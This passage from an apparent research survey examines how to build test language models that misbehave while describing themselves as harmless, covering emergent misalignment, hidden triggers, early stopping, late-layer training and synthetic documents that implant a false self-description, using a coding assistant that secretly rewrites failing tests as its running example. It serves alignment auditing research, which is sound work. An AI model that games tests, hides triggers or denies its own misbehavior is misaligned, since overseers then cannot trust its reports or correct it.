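| | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

All three models rated themselves as more harmful after they became harmful. When Vaugrante and colleagues retrained them, the full model's behavior and self-rating both recovered. Nano's self-rated harmfulness fell most of the way back to its original level, but its behavior barely improved. Retraining had accidentally produced something like the test model builders want, one that behaves badly but describes itself as mostly harmless.

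The size of nano's error is uncertain, because the harmfulness score is based on the worst of ten answers, while the self-rating presumably reflects typical behavior. But the original nano scored only 0.07 on the same measure, so the retrained model was clearly more harmful than it rated itself. Nobody has tested whether it believed its self-rating.

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to call itself misaligned as part of the new behavior, without examining itself. Either way, the model answers accurately when asked, which is an obstacle for a builder who wants a model that is ignorant of its own behavior.

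### Hidden triggers, narrow conditions and smaller models

Models could distinguish the habits of different characters they played, but had more trouble with behavior that depends on a hidden trigger. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to steer the user toward one of two words, depending on a code number in the user's message. They then asked the model, without showing it a code, whether its behavior depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for models trained on the same data but with the codes and words unrelated.

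The difference shows that the model had learned something about its trigger. But an interviewer would rarely have a matched comparison model, and without one, either model's answers would look like a confession. In the updated version, the trigger-trained models differed significantly from their comparison models in four of five settings.

The models could not state the trigger when asked an open-ended question. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned to go from A to B often cannot go from B to A. The training examples go from trigger to behavior, but the question goes from behavior to trigger. When they added some reversed examples to the training data, the models could name their triggers. When a trigger was in the prompt, models described their current goal about as well as models with only one goal.

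Smaller models seem even worse at reporting on their triggers. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. It learned this almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, found that two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters could not name their triggers at all, and reversed examples barely helped. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded guesses that set off the behavior, did teach models to name them. A model that cannot name its trigger may therefore learn to do so if someone trains it to search.

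These tests give little evidence about whether the models knew of the behavior itself. A coding assistant that rewrites tests only when a ticket mentions a deadline, for example, might be unable to name the deadline as the cause and still say that it sometimes rewrites tests. To show that a narrow trigger leaves a model as unaware of its behavior as builders need, someone would have to ask the model about the behavior as well as the trigger.

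For behavior without a trigger, the evidence on how model size affects self-knowledge is mixed. Gemma 2 9B described its risk-seeking correctly every time in Bozoukov and colleagues' tests, and the three sizes of GPT-4.1 gave similar self-ratings after the trivia training. But after training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 mini was more harmful than the full model (0.56 against 0.41) and rated itself as much less harmful (0.24 against 0.59). It may be easier to keep a small model from describing its behavior accurately, but a small model is also a worse stand-in for the capable systems that detection methods are meant for.

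Training less uniform behavior may be another way to produce the mismatch. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts barely predicted where they misbehaved more and where less. This seems to conflict with the results on trained behavior, but Betley and colleagues tested large shifts that affected almost every choice, and a model can learn that it is risk-seeking without learning which lotteries tempt it most. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's rate of behavior across situations exists only as a policy in the weights and is not represented in any single run. A moderate flaw that varies with the situation might therefore leave less self-knowledge than one that is always present. Nobody has tested this directly by training both kinds of flaw into the same model.

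*Introspection Adapters* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models to report what they have learned, describes self-awareness that nobody trained for as unreliable. Such self-awareness is a poor basis for oversight, but it is common enough that a builder who leaves out every description of a consistent flaw should still expect the model to report it at least some of the time. To keep the model unaware of the flaw, the builder needs training that changes its behavior without changing its self-description to match. This seems to have happened in the retrained nano model and in some narrow fine-tunes that act harmfully while calling themselves aligned.

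## Narrow fine-tunes that act harmfully and call themselves aligned

Emergent misalignment can make a model harmful while leaving its description of itself mostly unchanged. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on six narrow kinds of bad examples. All six versions became broadly harmful, but three still identified themselves as aligned AI systems. This was surprising because the GPT-4.1 models in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* had rated themselves as more harmful after becoming more harmful.

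Weckauff and colleagues' three models are close to what builders of test models want, although they were not built for that purpose. The models make denials that nobody trained them to make.

### Six versions of one model

Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on six separate datasets. One was the insecure code used in earlier work on emergent misalignment, and the other five contained bad advice about medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security. They trained a rank-32 adapter on each dataset for one pass, with the same settings and a single random seed.

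Each model answered 350 questions about topics such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. GPT-4o mini scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as harmful. The main figure is the share of questions for which at least one of ten answers was harmful. Many of the questions are open requests for harmful content, such as a joke about disabled people or a way to forge a diploma, so a harmful answer may mean only that the model has stopped refusing.

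The self-assessment test used the same four formats as the GPT-4.1 study, and its scores run from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). In a new test, each model read 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and chose which system in each pair it more closely resembled. Each pair contrasted a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes and declines dangerous requests with a harmful system, such as one that considers gender equality unnecessary.

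The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively, but chose the aligned description every time. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent-persona models and the second group inverted-persona models, where a persona is the character a model speaks as.

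### How large the mismatch is

Scoring behavior by the worst of ten answers, but the choice between descriptions by the majority of ten, makes the mismatch look larger. If a model chose the misaligned description in one run out of five, that description would win only about one of the 150 majority votes.

The worst-of-ten figure also says little about how often a model is harmful. If every answer has the same probability p of being harmful, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in ten is

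1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

This equals 65% when p is about 10%. Some questions provoke harmful answers more easily than others, which can only raise the average rate, so 10% is a minimum for the insecure-code model. The same calculation gives minimums of about 30% for the security model and 22% for the legal one. If the insecure-code model is near its minimum, it does resemble the aligned system more closely, and its choice is correct. The security and legal models are better candidates for self-ignorance, though a builder would want to know how often their single answers are harmful before using them.

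On the self-assessment test, the inverted models did not call themselves fully aligned. They scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had averaged 0.36 on a similar scale, and that study counted them as self-aware. The two papers' results are therefore closer than their conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from the new forced choice.

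An average of 0.3 could come from a model that alternates between calling itself aligned and misaligned, rather than one that believes it is somewhat misaligned, so builders should look at the individual answers. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more extreme and less consistent. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and models from all four families tested became less consistent when they answered the same question again. Training on secure code had similar but smaller effects.

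### Recognizing its own answers

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The security and legal models showed the same pattern. The finance, sports and medical models picked their own very harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, respectively, but did no better than chance on their harmless ones.

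They treat this as independent support for the split, but the design makes it less independent than it looks. Each answer appeared beside an alternative of the opposite harmfulness, so a model could get the inverted pattern without recognizing anything, by always choosing the harmless option. That rule would give 100% for harmless answers and 0% for harmful ones, close to the insecure-code model's 97% and 14%. It would also make a model choose the aligned description every time.

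Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether models could tell their own news summaries from Claude's, a task in which harmfulness gives no clue to who wrote the text. After training that causes emergent misalignment, almost every model they tested fell to about chance, including versions of Qwen 2.5 32B trained on financial and medical advice. The models in the other experiment are therefore unlikely to have been recognizing their own writing.

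In another test, the models predicted the harm score a judge would give their answer, either before writing it or after seeing it. This test did not separate the two groups. All six models predicted too much harm for their harmless answers and too little for their harmful ones, as they would if they guessed near the middle of the scale. A model convinced that it was harmless should have predicted low scores throughout, so this result is evidence against the inverted models firmly holding that false belief. The models made the same errors when they rated other models' answers, so the errors came at least partly from difficulty judging harm in general.

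### Separate directions for harm and self-assessment

Weckauff and colleagues then looked for signs of the split in the models' internal activity. At every eighth layer, they averaged the activity over harmful answers, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction d_harm. They found a direction d_self in the same way, by comparing answers in which the model rated itself misaligned with answers in which it rated itself aligned. The similarity of the two is

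cos = d_harm · d_self,

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was close to 0 in every model.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the models encode harmful behavior and self-assessment independently, so training can change one without the other. That is possible, but the two directions were just as separate in the coherent models, so their separation can't explain why only three models came out inverted. The separation is also weak evidence of independence. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, and these two came from very different tasks, one with prose answers and the other mostly with labels and numbers.

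The researchers also trained activation probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal activity. The probes for self-assessment were very accurate, but they used activity from the answer itself, so they may only have detected the rating the model was giving. The probes do not show whether a model that calls itself aligned also represents the fact that it is harmful.

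Changing the activity would be more informative. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a misalignment direction from a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. They tested only the effect on behavior. Measuring self-ratings before and after this change as well would show whether the behavior and the self-report depend on a common cause.

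Weckauff and colleagues found that training can change a model's self-report alone. They trained Qwen on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, then on financial, sports or medical advice. Compared with training on the advice alone, this raised self-assessed misalignment but hardly changed harmfulness. A builder would want self-assessed misalignment to fall instead, but this result is more direct evidence than the angle between two directions that self-assessment and harmfulness can change separately.

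### Ignorance, habit or concealment

The security and legal models meet the first requirement for a test model, since they misbehave at a measurable rate. They only partly meet the second, because they deny being misaligned when they have to choose a description but partly admit it when they rate themselves. The third requirement, that they have no accurate self-belief behind the denial, is untested.

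The simplest explanation is that the original model's habit of describing itself as a good assistant survived the training. The inverted models would then be self-ignorant because they inherited a conditioned response from Qwen, not because they have a false belief about themselves. But the habit cannot be very rigid, because the same training recipe overturned it in the other three models.

A model may also call itself aligned to conceal its misalignment. We would expect this from a model that learned from insecure code to act like a covert saboteur. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that deception increased in all eight models they trained on a range of such datasets, although the increase was negligible in one.

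The tests also covered only broad character. The insecure-code model might describe its code as insecure, as the related Qwen model did in Bozoukov and colleagues' tests, and still rate itself as aligned overall. If so, it would not test self-ignorance for an auditor looking for insecure code. To rule this out, a builder would need to ask about the specific behavior as well as alignment.

### The check on Llama

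Weckauff and colleagues repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 70B, using the same data and training settings.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Claimed its own very harmful answers | Claimed its own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |
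| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |

The same three datasets produced the inverted pattern in Llama, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the mismatch was smaller, because the inverted Llama models were less harmful than their Qwen counterparts and rated themselves as more misaligned. Each figure for harmless answers in the top three rows is based on only six to eight answers.

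### Why the training data might decide the outcome

Weckauff and colleagues do not know which property of the data causes the split, but it may be how openly the examples show harm. Drake and Eberstadt had four of the datasets rated for explicitness. Insecure code scored lowest, at 38, followed by medical advice at 48, financial advice at 53 and extreme sports at 66. Openly harmful advice may teach a model to play a character who would admit to being bad, while code with an unmentioned flaw could come from an assistant that otherwise seems normal.

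This fits the four datasets they rated, but they did not rate the legal and security advice, which produced the clearest mismatches. Explicitness also did not predict how far misalignment spread. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights of Qwen 2.5 32B, training on medical advice produced 21.7% misaligned answers, while training on the more explicit sports advice produced 6.4%.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote obviously and subtly wrong answers in eight domains, including law, health and finance, and trained GPT-4o on each set. Obviously wrong answers tended to activate internal features linked to sarcasm, while subtly wrong ones activated a feature linked to understatement. These training sets could be used to test whether subtlety causes the inverted pattern. If it does, subtly wrong medical advice should produce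 the pattern and obviously wrong legal advice should not.

The split between coherent and inverted models exactly matches the origin of the data. The financial, sports and medical datasets came from one earlier paper, the legal and security datasets from another, and the insecure code from a third. Differences in how each research team generated its examples could therefore explain the split just as well as differences in subject, which may not matter at all.

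The "coherent" models may also be less coherent than the name suggests. When Tagade and colleagues asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most, including Qwen models trained on financial and medical advice, gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. On this view, training on that advice damages the assistant's identity, while the inverted models may have kept more of it.

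GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code kept a stable identity until Tagade and colleagues told it to answer as a Python string. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in behavior when they trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% when instructed to answer as a Python string. Questions about the self may fail to bring out the character that gives the harmful answers. Builders should therefore repeat these questions in the format of the training data before concluding that a model lacks knowledge of its own behavior.

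### Fewer models to choose from

Emergent misalignment may also become a less reliable source of test models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured how much harmful behavior increased, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, but only 0.079 and 0.001 for the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The Qwen result may be an artifact, because the adapter changed the attention weights in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be ordinary damage from the training.

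## Using training length and layer to keep a behavior out of self-report

The mismatches in the narrow fine-tunes were accidental, and nobody knows which property of the data produced them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau found that self-knowledge is affected by how long training runs and which layers it changes, both of which a builder can control. They made pairs of models that choose almost equally well but differ greatly in how accurately they describe their choices. Such a pair is useful for testing a questioning method because, if the method works on one model and fails on the other, the difference in self-knowledge is the likely reason.

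### Choosing for a fictitious character

The setting comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), in which Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, which determined the right choice. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

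The researchers then gave the models new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained them. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models. The models can't have inferred the weights from a familiar type of character, because the weights were random. Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

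However, the models may have learned an accurate description along with the preference, rather than inspecting the preference to report it. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) calls this causal bypassing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) likewise notes that such reports could come from stored self-knowledge.

### The two correlations

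Atkinson and colleagues describe each character with three lists of five weights. The target p is what the training examples follow, p̂ is what the model's choices imply, and p̃ is what the model reports. A character values an option x at

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that attribute i can take. The two measures are

decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

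faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃).

Take an invented character who buys bicycles and likes them heavy.

| | Weight | Price | Gears | Comfort | Luggage space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 100 | −60 | 20 | −40 | 80 |
| Implied by choices p̂ | 100 | −50 | 30 | −50 | 70 |
| Report p̃, early in training | 0 | −80 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Report p̃, late in training | 60 | −70 | 60 | −10 | 60 |

Suppose two bicycles differ only in weight and price, and one is heavier by 30% of the possible weight range and more expensive by 20% of the price range. The difference in value is 100 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.2 = 18, so the character should choose the heavier one.

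For simplicity, this example uses the same choices at both stages, so decision performance is 0.99 at both. Faithfulness is 0.24 for the early report, which describes a fairly ordinary cyclist, and 0.87 for the late one. Because a correlation ignores scale, a model that reported half of every weight in p̂ would still have a faithfulness of 1.

### Good choices come before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and all sizes reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before this training, every model larger than 0.6B was already somewhat faithful, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training on random preferences changed the choices, and only the 32B model began to regain faithfulness.

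They tuned the 32B training further, which gave the early and late checkpoints described earlier.

| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With 32 examples per training step, the model had trained on about 320 choices per character by the first checkpoint and 960 by the second. A builder who wants to keep the behavior out of the model's self-reports would stop at the first checkpoint, where the model has learned most of the behavior but describes it poorly.

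The length of this window depends on the model and the training settings. GPT-4o gave moderately accurate reports after training on only 50 choices per character. When Atkinson and colleagues trained Gemma 4 models with 15 configurations, faithfulness either rose along with decision performance or stayed low, so they found no delay within a run. The only runs that combined strong choices with faithful reports came from the 31B model, and every other run with strong choices ended with a faithfulness of 0.3 or less. These low-faithfulness runs may be more useful to a builder than an early Qwen checkpoint, because the mismatch lasted to the end of training.

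A faithfulness score can also be too low. The 4B and 8B Qwen models ended up with clearly negative scores, so their reports tended to reverse their real preferences. An interviewer who noticed this could learn something about those preferences by reversing the answers. A score near zero is closer to what you would expect from a model that doesn't know its own preferences.

A more serious problem for the early checkpoint is that its faithfulness was poor only when it answered without reasoning first. When the same model was allowed to reason before answering, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, though this was a single run. The model may have worked out its preferences by thinking through what it would choose, in which case the early checkpoint is a poor test model for any interview that allows reasoning. Or reasoning may have pulled its early choices back toward common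 sense, where they matched its common-sense reports. In that case, reasoning weakens the behavior itself.

### Where the model stores the preference

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the adapter. The 32B model has 64 layers, which process the text in order. They removed the adapter from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on, and did the same starting from the last layer. After each removal, they measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target. The layers where the match drops most steeply are roughly where the preference enters the computation. In the faithful checkpoint, the steepest drop came five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one.

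They hypothesize that the original model already has machinery for putting what it knows into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if an earlier layer has supplied it. A preference that enters later can still affect the choice between option A and option B, but it arrives too late to affect the report. They do not explain why longer training moves the preference to earlier layers.

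Research on ordinary facts makes this plausible. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied questions that require a model to identify something and then recall a fact about it. Lower layers handle the first step and upper layers the second, and the model gets some questions wrong because it finishes the first step too late. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer often produced the right answer. The same method would be a good test of the unfaithful checkpoint. If its reports became accurate, that would mean the model has the preference but can't access it when describing itself.

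*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) found that models retrieve newly trained facts by two routes. One adds the fact while the model reads a name, and the other recalls it at the last word before the answer. In some cases, either route was enough by itself. Training on choices could therefore build a late route that works when the model has to answer "A" or "B" but not when it has to state a weight.

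Atkinson and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters which layers are trained. They used the 14B model, which has 40 layers and gave unfaithful reports when they trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more faithful. Training only the later layers didn't help, so the improvement didn't come simply from changing fewer layers. Faithfulness was about zero when they froze the first 20 or more layers and negative when they froze the first 5 to 15.

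This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the experimenters chose which layers to train. It suggests a second way to build an ignorant model, by training only the later half of its layers. But the 14B model was already unfaithful when all its layers were trained, so the experiment shows that training early layers can create self-knowledge, not that training only late layers can prevent it. A stronger test would train only the late layers of the 32B model for at least 3,000 steps, since that model does become faithful when all its layers are trained.

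Whether a model can report other behaviors also depends on the layer trained, but the best layers are not always in the same part of the network. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on inputs and outputs of the function 3x + 2. An adapter on one early layer let the model describe the function, but adapters on late layers or on all layers mostly did not. For risk-seeking, the best layers were between 20 and 30. In Bozoukov and colleagues' tests on a different model, layer 6 was the best single layer for reporting insecure code. A builder would have to test each behavior separately to find how late the adapter must be to keep that behavior out of self-report.

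### Thirty-two matched pairs

The faithful checkpoint also makes better choices, so the two checkpoints differ in more than faithfulness. To get closer matches, Atkinson and colleagues froze both checkpoints and trained a small adapter on top of each, for one new character at a time. The two adapters in a pair had the same starting point, data and settings. They kept a pair only if both models reached a decision performance of at least 0.9, with faithfulness below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one. This left 32 pairs.

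After only 24 steps of extra training, the models built on the late checkpoint reported the new preferences accurately. Long training had apparently prepared the model to report preferences of this kind, not just those of the original 100 characters. The choice of starting model therefore matters, because one that has already had a lot of similar training may quickly learn to report its own behavior accurately.

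Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could tell the two groups apart without checking the reports. They turned each small adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps. At each step, they used gradients, which show how a small change in one part affects the output, to estimate how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's answer. They did this once for choices and once for reports. Each task gave a long list of contributions, a for choices and b for reports, and the attribution similarity is the cosine between them:

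similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Suppose an adapter has three parts. If they contribute (3, 1, 0) to choices and (3, 0, 1) to reports, both tasks rely mainly on the first part and the similarity is 0.9. If the contributions to reports are instead (0, 1, 3), the similarity is 0.1.

The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (interval 0.16 to 0.36). Contributions to the reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to the choices peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones, as the storage hypothesis predicts.

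These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also ran a causal check. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance to one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The measure is less useful for judging a single model. Scores varied widely among the faithful models (standard deviation 0.26) and overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of faithfulness but a low score as only weak evidence against it. A builder who wants to confirm a model's ignorance would therefore have to rely on the weaker evidence of a low score.

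The comparison is also confounded by training length. Every faithful model uses the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one uses the early checkpoint, so the similarity could reflect some other effect of longer training. Comparing characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, and is possible because the model described some characters better than others. Among these characters, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38. The link between shared computation and accurate reports is therefore much less certain than the difference between the two groups suggests.

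### What a misaligned version would need

The models in these experiments have harmless preferences, and they lack accurate self-knowledge about how they choose when playing Macbeth or Gregor Samsa. The early checkpoint gives inaccurate numbers, but none of the models denies anything, so they are very different from an assistant that tampers with tests and says it never would.

To adapt the method, a builder could give the coding assistant hidden weights for when it rewrites a failing test, based on factors such as the length of the test, the age of the file and whether the ticket mentions a deadline. The training examples would need to show the assistant acting as itself, without a character's name in the prompt. The builder could then compare the weights the assistant reports with the ones its behavior implies, as with the bicycles.

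As with hidden triggers, the assistant could be wrong about all of the weights and still admit that it rewrites tests. The builder would therefore also have to compare how often the assistant predicts it will rewrite tests with how often it actually does.

Preventing a model from admitting a behavior may be much harder than preventing it from accurately knowing its preference weights. GPT-4o began to describe itself as risk-seeking after 32 examples, and GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after training on 800 wrong trivia answers. According to Wang and colleagues, training on risky choices draws on a concept the model already has. Models have no such concept for a random set of preferences about washing machines, which may be why they took so long to report those preferences accurately. "Cheats on tests" is probably closer to risk-seeking in this respect. If so, a model could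 begin to describe the behavior very soon after learning it.

A more encouraging result on harmful training comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and tested checkpoints during training. In the runs that produced broad misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code skill by the last checkpoint before the misalignment was detectable. For DeepSeek V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. If a model starts to see itself as harmful when it becomes broadly misaligned, stopping training at that checkpoint might leave a model that writes insecure code but still considers itself a good assistant. The paper did not measure self-reports, and such a model might still say that its code is insecure.

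A builder could try combining early stopping with late-layer training, and measure both the behavior and the self-report at every checkpoint. Late-layer training likely has an advantage, because a model that is ignorant of its behavior only because training stopped early could lose that ignorance in any later round of training, such as one that makes it act more like a deployed assistant. The builder would also have to repeat the measurements with reasoning switched on, since many current models reason before answering and the early Qwen checkpoint's ignorance disappeared when it did so.

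## Implanting a false self-description with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) might give a model a false description of itself, whereas stopping training early or training only late layers can at most keep it from learning an accurate one. In SDF, a builder trains a model further on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. To make a coding assistant that rewrites tests but believes it leaves them alone, the builder would train it to rewrite tests and, separately, train it on generated documents about an assistant known for leaving tests alone.

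The documents don't have to show the model answering questions about itself. If it later denies rewriting tests, the denial is based on information in the documents, whereas a model trained directly on denials may have learned only to repeat them. The main difficulty is that training on documents about a model's behavior also changes that behavior, so the false description may become true.

### How SDF works

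*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used SDF to teach models 24 false facts, usually one per model. One false fact was that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F.

They started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. The description helps keep thousands of documents consistent. For example, if the claim were that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the documents would have to agree on whether a year on Earth was still the same length.

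A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and revised them after a round of criticism. Each document was about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and generating 40,000 documents cost about $80.

Slocum and colleagues put the same short marker at the start of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then trained an adapter on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict this text, as in pretraining, but excluded the marker from the loss. The model could then learn the claim but bring it up mainly when the marker was present. Without the marker and the web pages, models mentioned the claim in conversations where it was barely relevant.

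Documents worked much better when they were consistent with the world they described and when they stated the claim directly, but their realism and the apparent credibility of their sources made little difference. In one experiment, *Believe It or Not* kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts hardly changed models' answers to direct questions, but it made models much better at using the claim in other reasoning. Models typically came to believe plausible claims with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and needed more for implausible ones.

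The last step is to check whether the model believes the claim, which takes more than asking it.

### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues first tested generality, meaning whether models use the false claim when nobody mentions it. They had models write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Models trained with SDF usually relied on the claim, except where it was wildly implausible. So did models that had only read it in a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. AlphaEdit, which edits specific weights to change one association at a time, mostly failed to make models use it.

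The prompted models' beliefs were much less robust. The researchers told models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against it over four turns. Most SDF beliefs survived all of this, while prompted models often gave theirs up. Extra reasoning also did little to weaken the SDF beliefs. Qwen3 32B was about as likely to affirm the false facts after 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning as after none. For a test model, that is an advantage over the early Qwen checkpoint in Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, which described itself much more accurately when it could reason first.

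These challenges also help to distinguish belief from pretense. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its own reasoning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise, using documents to train a model to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs gave way to repeated pushback more easily than SDF beliefs did.

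Slocum and colleagues used activation probes, trained to separate true statements from false ones, to test whether models internally represent implanted claims as true. The probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes to tell the two sets apart, and tested each probe on a fact it had not seen. These probes detected most of the false facts. Only some highly plausible ones, about events near the end of the model's training data, still passed as true. But the probes may be detecting traces of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words expressing surprise, so the result doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false facts.

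SDF was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called the law false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The more probability the original model assigned to the false claim relative to the true one, the better SDF worked, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures.

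*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports weaker generalization. Training on documents about factory farming, gig work and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitudes models expressed when asked directly, but not their behavior on downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political opinions did change behavior on those tasks. The documents' topics involve value judgments more than an oven temperature does, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only isolated factual beliefs. A builder should therefore probably keep value judgments out of the false self-description as much as possible.

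### Applying it to the model itself

For the coding assistant, the documents could describe an audit that examined 12,000 of its bug fixes and found no altered tests. They could also describe software teams that no longer review its changes to test files, and a textbook that uses it as an example of a system that reports failure instead of hiding it. The documents would have to use the name the assistant knows as its own, or it may learn the claim about some other system. Even then, a model may know what is said about a model with its name without adopting it, as *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* found for harmful beliefs attributed to Qwen3.

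The claim should be easy to implant because many models already deny that they game tests, so a lower forecast will be only weak evidence that the implanting worked. The builder can learn more by checking whether the model believes in the audit and the changed review practices, which the original model has no reason to know about. The builder can adapt the tests that Slocum and colleagues used for false claims about cakes as follows.

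| Test | False claim about cakes | False claim about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Write a checklist for reviewing its own bug fixes |
| Indirect consequence | Describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen | Decide which of its changes a second developer should read |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Estimate how many of 10,000 fixes will need a test restored |
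| Challenge | Debate a model that argues for 350°F | Debate a model that shows it transcripts of its own edits |

The last row is the hardest case because the coding assistant produces evidence against its belief every time it rewrites a test. A model with a false belief about oven temperatures doesn't have this problem, since it never bakes. The assistant might repeat its false belief in an interview about its general conduct but abandon it in a confession after a task, so a builder should test both.

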